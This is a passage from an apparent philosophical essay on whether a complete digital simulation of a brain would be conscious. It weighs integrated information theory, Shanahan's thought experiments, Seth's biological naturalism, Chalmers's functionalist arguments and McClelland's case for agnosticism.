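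Kanai and Ma also question exclusion, the theory's rule that any given set of parts can be conscious at only one level of detail, the level with the most integration. They leave open the possibility that a system could be conscious at several levels at once. A simulation might then have experience at the level of its simulated neurons, whether or not it has any at the level of its transistors.

These are reasons to doubt the verdict, but they don't establish its opposite. Nobody has shown that simulated neurons form a highly integrated set under a better division of the hardware. Kanai and Ma have no rule for choosing the right level, whereas integrated information theory does.

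Shanahan uses a thought experiment about self-knowledge to challenge integrated information theory's claim that a digital simulation of a brain would not be conscious. He imagines that someone secretly replaces Tononi's neurons with a digital simulation. The twin still defends the theory and insists that he is conscious. Then he sees a scan of his head that reveals the replacement. He can reject the scan, deny that he is conscious, or give up the theory's claim about simulations. Shanahan expects him to give up the claim.

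The twin's claim to be conscious can't refute the theory, which implies that an unconscious machine could say anything a person says. But Shanahan adds that the original Tononi is in no better position to make that claim. People don't base their claims to be conscious on measurements of the integrated information in their brains. The same functional steps lead Tononi and his twin to make the claim, and the amount of integrated information plays no part in those steps.

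*Only what exists can cause* suggests how a supporter might answer. When a person decides to raise a hand, the cause is the experience of deciding, which belongs to a large complex. If a burst of activity in the spinal cord raises the hand of someone in deep sleep, the cause is scattered over many tiny complexes. By the same reasoning, Tononi's claim would come from his experience, while his twin's identical words would come from scattered parts of a computer. But neither of them could tell from this reasoning which kind of cause produced his own words.

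In Shanahan's other thought experiment, someone offers a supporter of the theory 10,000 dollars to undergo torture while a simulation runs in place of his brain. Afterwards his neurons will take over again, and he will remember nothing of the torture. If the simulation feels nothing, he would earn the money without suffering, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would accept.

A refusal would be weak evidence against the theory, since someone could believe the theory and still be cautious. A person who is 90 percent sure that the simulation feels nothing would be taking a one-in-ten risk of real torture. The example does show that people should be very confident in a verdict on simulations before acting on it.

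### What living tissue might add

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth (2025) defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He allows that life might not require carbon. On this view, even the engineer's silicon brain might not be conscious, even if its causal structure satisfied integrated information theory.

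Seth argues that what a brain does is hard to separate from what it is. Software is separable from its hardware by design, because programmers and engineers make sure that the same program gives the same result on different machines. Nothing in evolution required a similar separation in brains. For example, nitric oxide carries signals in the brain by diffusing through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Seth also cites evidence that some spikes protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, which means a spike can help maintain the cell as well as carry a signal.

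These examples count against Chalmers's gradual replacement argument, which assumes that each surrogate responds exactly as the original neuron would. If no silicon part can do that, the person's behavior may change along with the experience, and the argument loses its force. The examples count less against the complete simulation, which could include nitric oxide as one more variable. Tracking its concentration at every micrometer would take a billion values for each cubic millimeter of tissue. That would require a huge amount of computation, but it doesn't imply that the simulation would lack something.

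Some nonliving systems are also inseparable from their material. Seth describes work by Adrian Thompson, who used a genetic algorithm to configure electronic chips. Some configurations relied on how far particular components were from the chip's power supply, and others worked only at a certain room temperature. The same configuration might have failed on another chip. Inseparability alone therefore can't explain why life should matter.

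### When the levels can't be separated

In 2025, Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru made the related argument that computation in the brain can't be separated from the physical scales at which it happens. Campero, Shiller and colleagues, in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, include the inseparability of the subcellular, neural and whole-system levels among 14 objections to digital consciousness. They distinguish objections that would make digital consciousness impossible from those that would only make it difficult in practice, and the force of this objection depends heavily on which kind it is.

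According to Seth, levels would be separable if the higher level were causally closed, meaning that intervening on it determines what happens next at that level as well as intervening on the finer details would. Suppose that two neurons have the same voltage and receive the same input, but one has plenty of energy in reserve and the other has almost none. If only the first one fires, voltage and input do not form a closed level, and a model that leaves out the energy reserve will sometimes predict spikes incorrectly.

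The modeler can add the reserve as a variable. It may depend on blood flow, which depends on the activity of other cells, so the modeler has to add those too. The objection is serious for existing simulations, because a point neuron or a passive dendrite may omit details that change the activity at higher levels. A simulation with nothing left out would include those details, so an objection to it has to rest on something that no added variable can supply.

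Continuous change and timing are possible candidates. A digital computer represents a smoothly changing voltage by a series of rounded numbers, so it can usually only approximate the brain's dynamics. Kanai and Ma describe when an approximation would be good enough. If the simulation's causal organization differs from the brain's by less than ε, and if a given difference in organization changes experience by at most L times as much, then

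difference in experience < L × ε

If ε = 0.01 and L = 3, the experiences would differ by less than 0.03 on whatever scale measures them. If L were 10,000, the bound would be 100, which is too large to be useful. Nobody knows the value of L or how to measure differences between experiences on such a scale, so a defender of simulation has to assume that the formula holds.

Timing raises a different problem. Seth points out that in the standard theory of computation, only the order of the steps matters. The whole-cortex simulation on Fugaku ran slower than real time, and a slower machine could take a year to simulate one second of activity and still produce the same results. If consciousness depends on how long events take, these runs aren't equivalent. A faster computer could match the overall pace, but it would still calculate the neurons' states in bursts instead of letting them change continuously.

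### Naming what is missing

Kanai and Ma conclude that if consciousness depends on internal organization, a simulation with the same organization as a conscious brain is also conscious. They acknowledge that this follows almost directly from their definitions and doesn't show that any ordinary computer has the right organization. The argument is useful because critics can't simply say "it's only a simulation" and have to name the structure that is missing.

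Chalmers defends the assumption that organization is what matters for consciousness. Besides gradual replacement, he imagines a device that switches control of a person between her brain and a functional duplicate of it. Suppose she is looking at a red apple that the duplicate would experience as blue. Each switch would change the color she experiences, but she could never remark on it, because both produce the same thoughts and words. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that such a large change could go unnoticed.

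Seth answers that experience can change without the person noticing, and that a perfect duplicate is probably impossible anyway. The second answer is better, since a thought experiment about an impossible device may tell us little about real brains. But it doesn't apply to the question here, which assumes a complete simulation. Anyone who grants that assumption has to explain why the woman's experience would come and go with the switch while everything she thinks and says about the apple stays the same.

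Biological naturalists can meet Kanai and Ma's demand by pointing to self-maintenance. A neuron continually rebuilds the membrane, channels and other parts that keep it alive. A simulated neuron has variables for these repairs, and if its simulated pumps stop, the program's output will show a dead cell, but the memory that stores the variables will be undamaged. The simulated repairs don't maintain the hardware that runs them, which depends on a power supply and technicians. Adding detail to the simulation can't remove this difference.

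Kanai and Ma ask what the difference is, what causal role living material plays in consciousness, and why nothing else could play that role. Seth offers reasons to think that metabolism and brain function are closely connected, but this doesn't show that brain function produces experience only because of metabolism. Integrated information theory at least derives its requirement from its list of the properties of experience, although a critic may reject the list or the derivation.

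### The case for suspending judgment

McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, thinks that neither side has the evidence to settle such questions. He argues that nobody has a deep explanation of consciousness, one that accounts for why a process comes with experience instead of happening without it. Without such an explanation, he concludes, nobody can justify a verdict on an advanced artificial system that has all the usual signs of consciousness.

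McClelland uses workspace theory as an example. Experiments suggest that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely. Researchers can cautiously extend this finding to a patient who can't speak or to another animal. But all the evidence comes from living organisms, so it fits the view that broadcasting is enough for consciousness and the view that it is enough only in living tissue equally well. He calls the point where the evidence stops helping an "epistemic wall".

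The same reasoning applies to the complete simulation. Suppose researchers proved that people lose consciousness whenever their apical dendrites decouple from the cell bodies. This would show that coupling matters in brains, but it would leave open whether simulated coupling is enough, because in every person tested the coupling would also be a physical process in a living cell.

McClelland thinks doubts about consciousness in the AI systems of 2024 were well-founded, and his argument for agnosticism concerns future systems that work on the same principles. An agnostic can still test models against a theory. If a theory requires neurons to affect one another, a digital twin's predicted neurons fail that requirement whether or not software can be conscious. The agnosticism applies to the further claim that a simulation that meets a theory's requirements is conscious.

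McClelland arguably asks for too much, because nobody has a deep explanation of consciousness in octopuses either, yet he accepts that scientists can estimate how likely it is. He replies that an octopus is an organism, like the people from whom the evidence comes. This assumes that being an organism matters more than having the same circuit, which a functionalist would reject. A complete simulation of a human brain would share far more of our neural organization than an octopus does, but it would lack the metabolism we share with octopuses. The evidence from people doesn't show which similarity matters more.

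A brain implant like the one Doerig and colleagues imagined wouldn't show whether a mechanism counts when it runs as software, even if the implant ran a biophysical simulation of the tissue it replaced. The person would say that nothing had changed, whether the simulated tissue contributed to her experience or only supplied the signals that led to her report.
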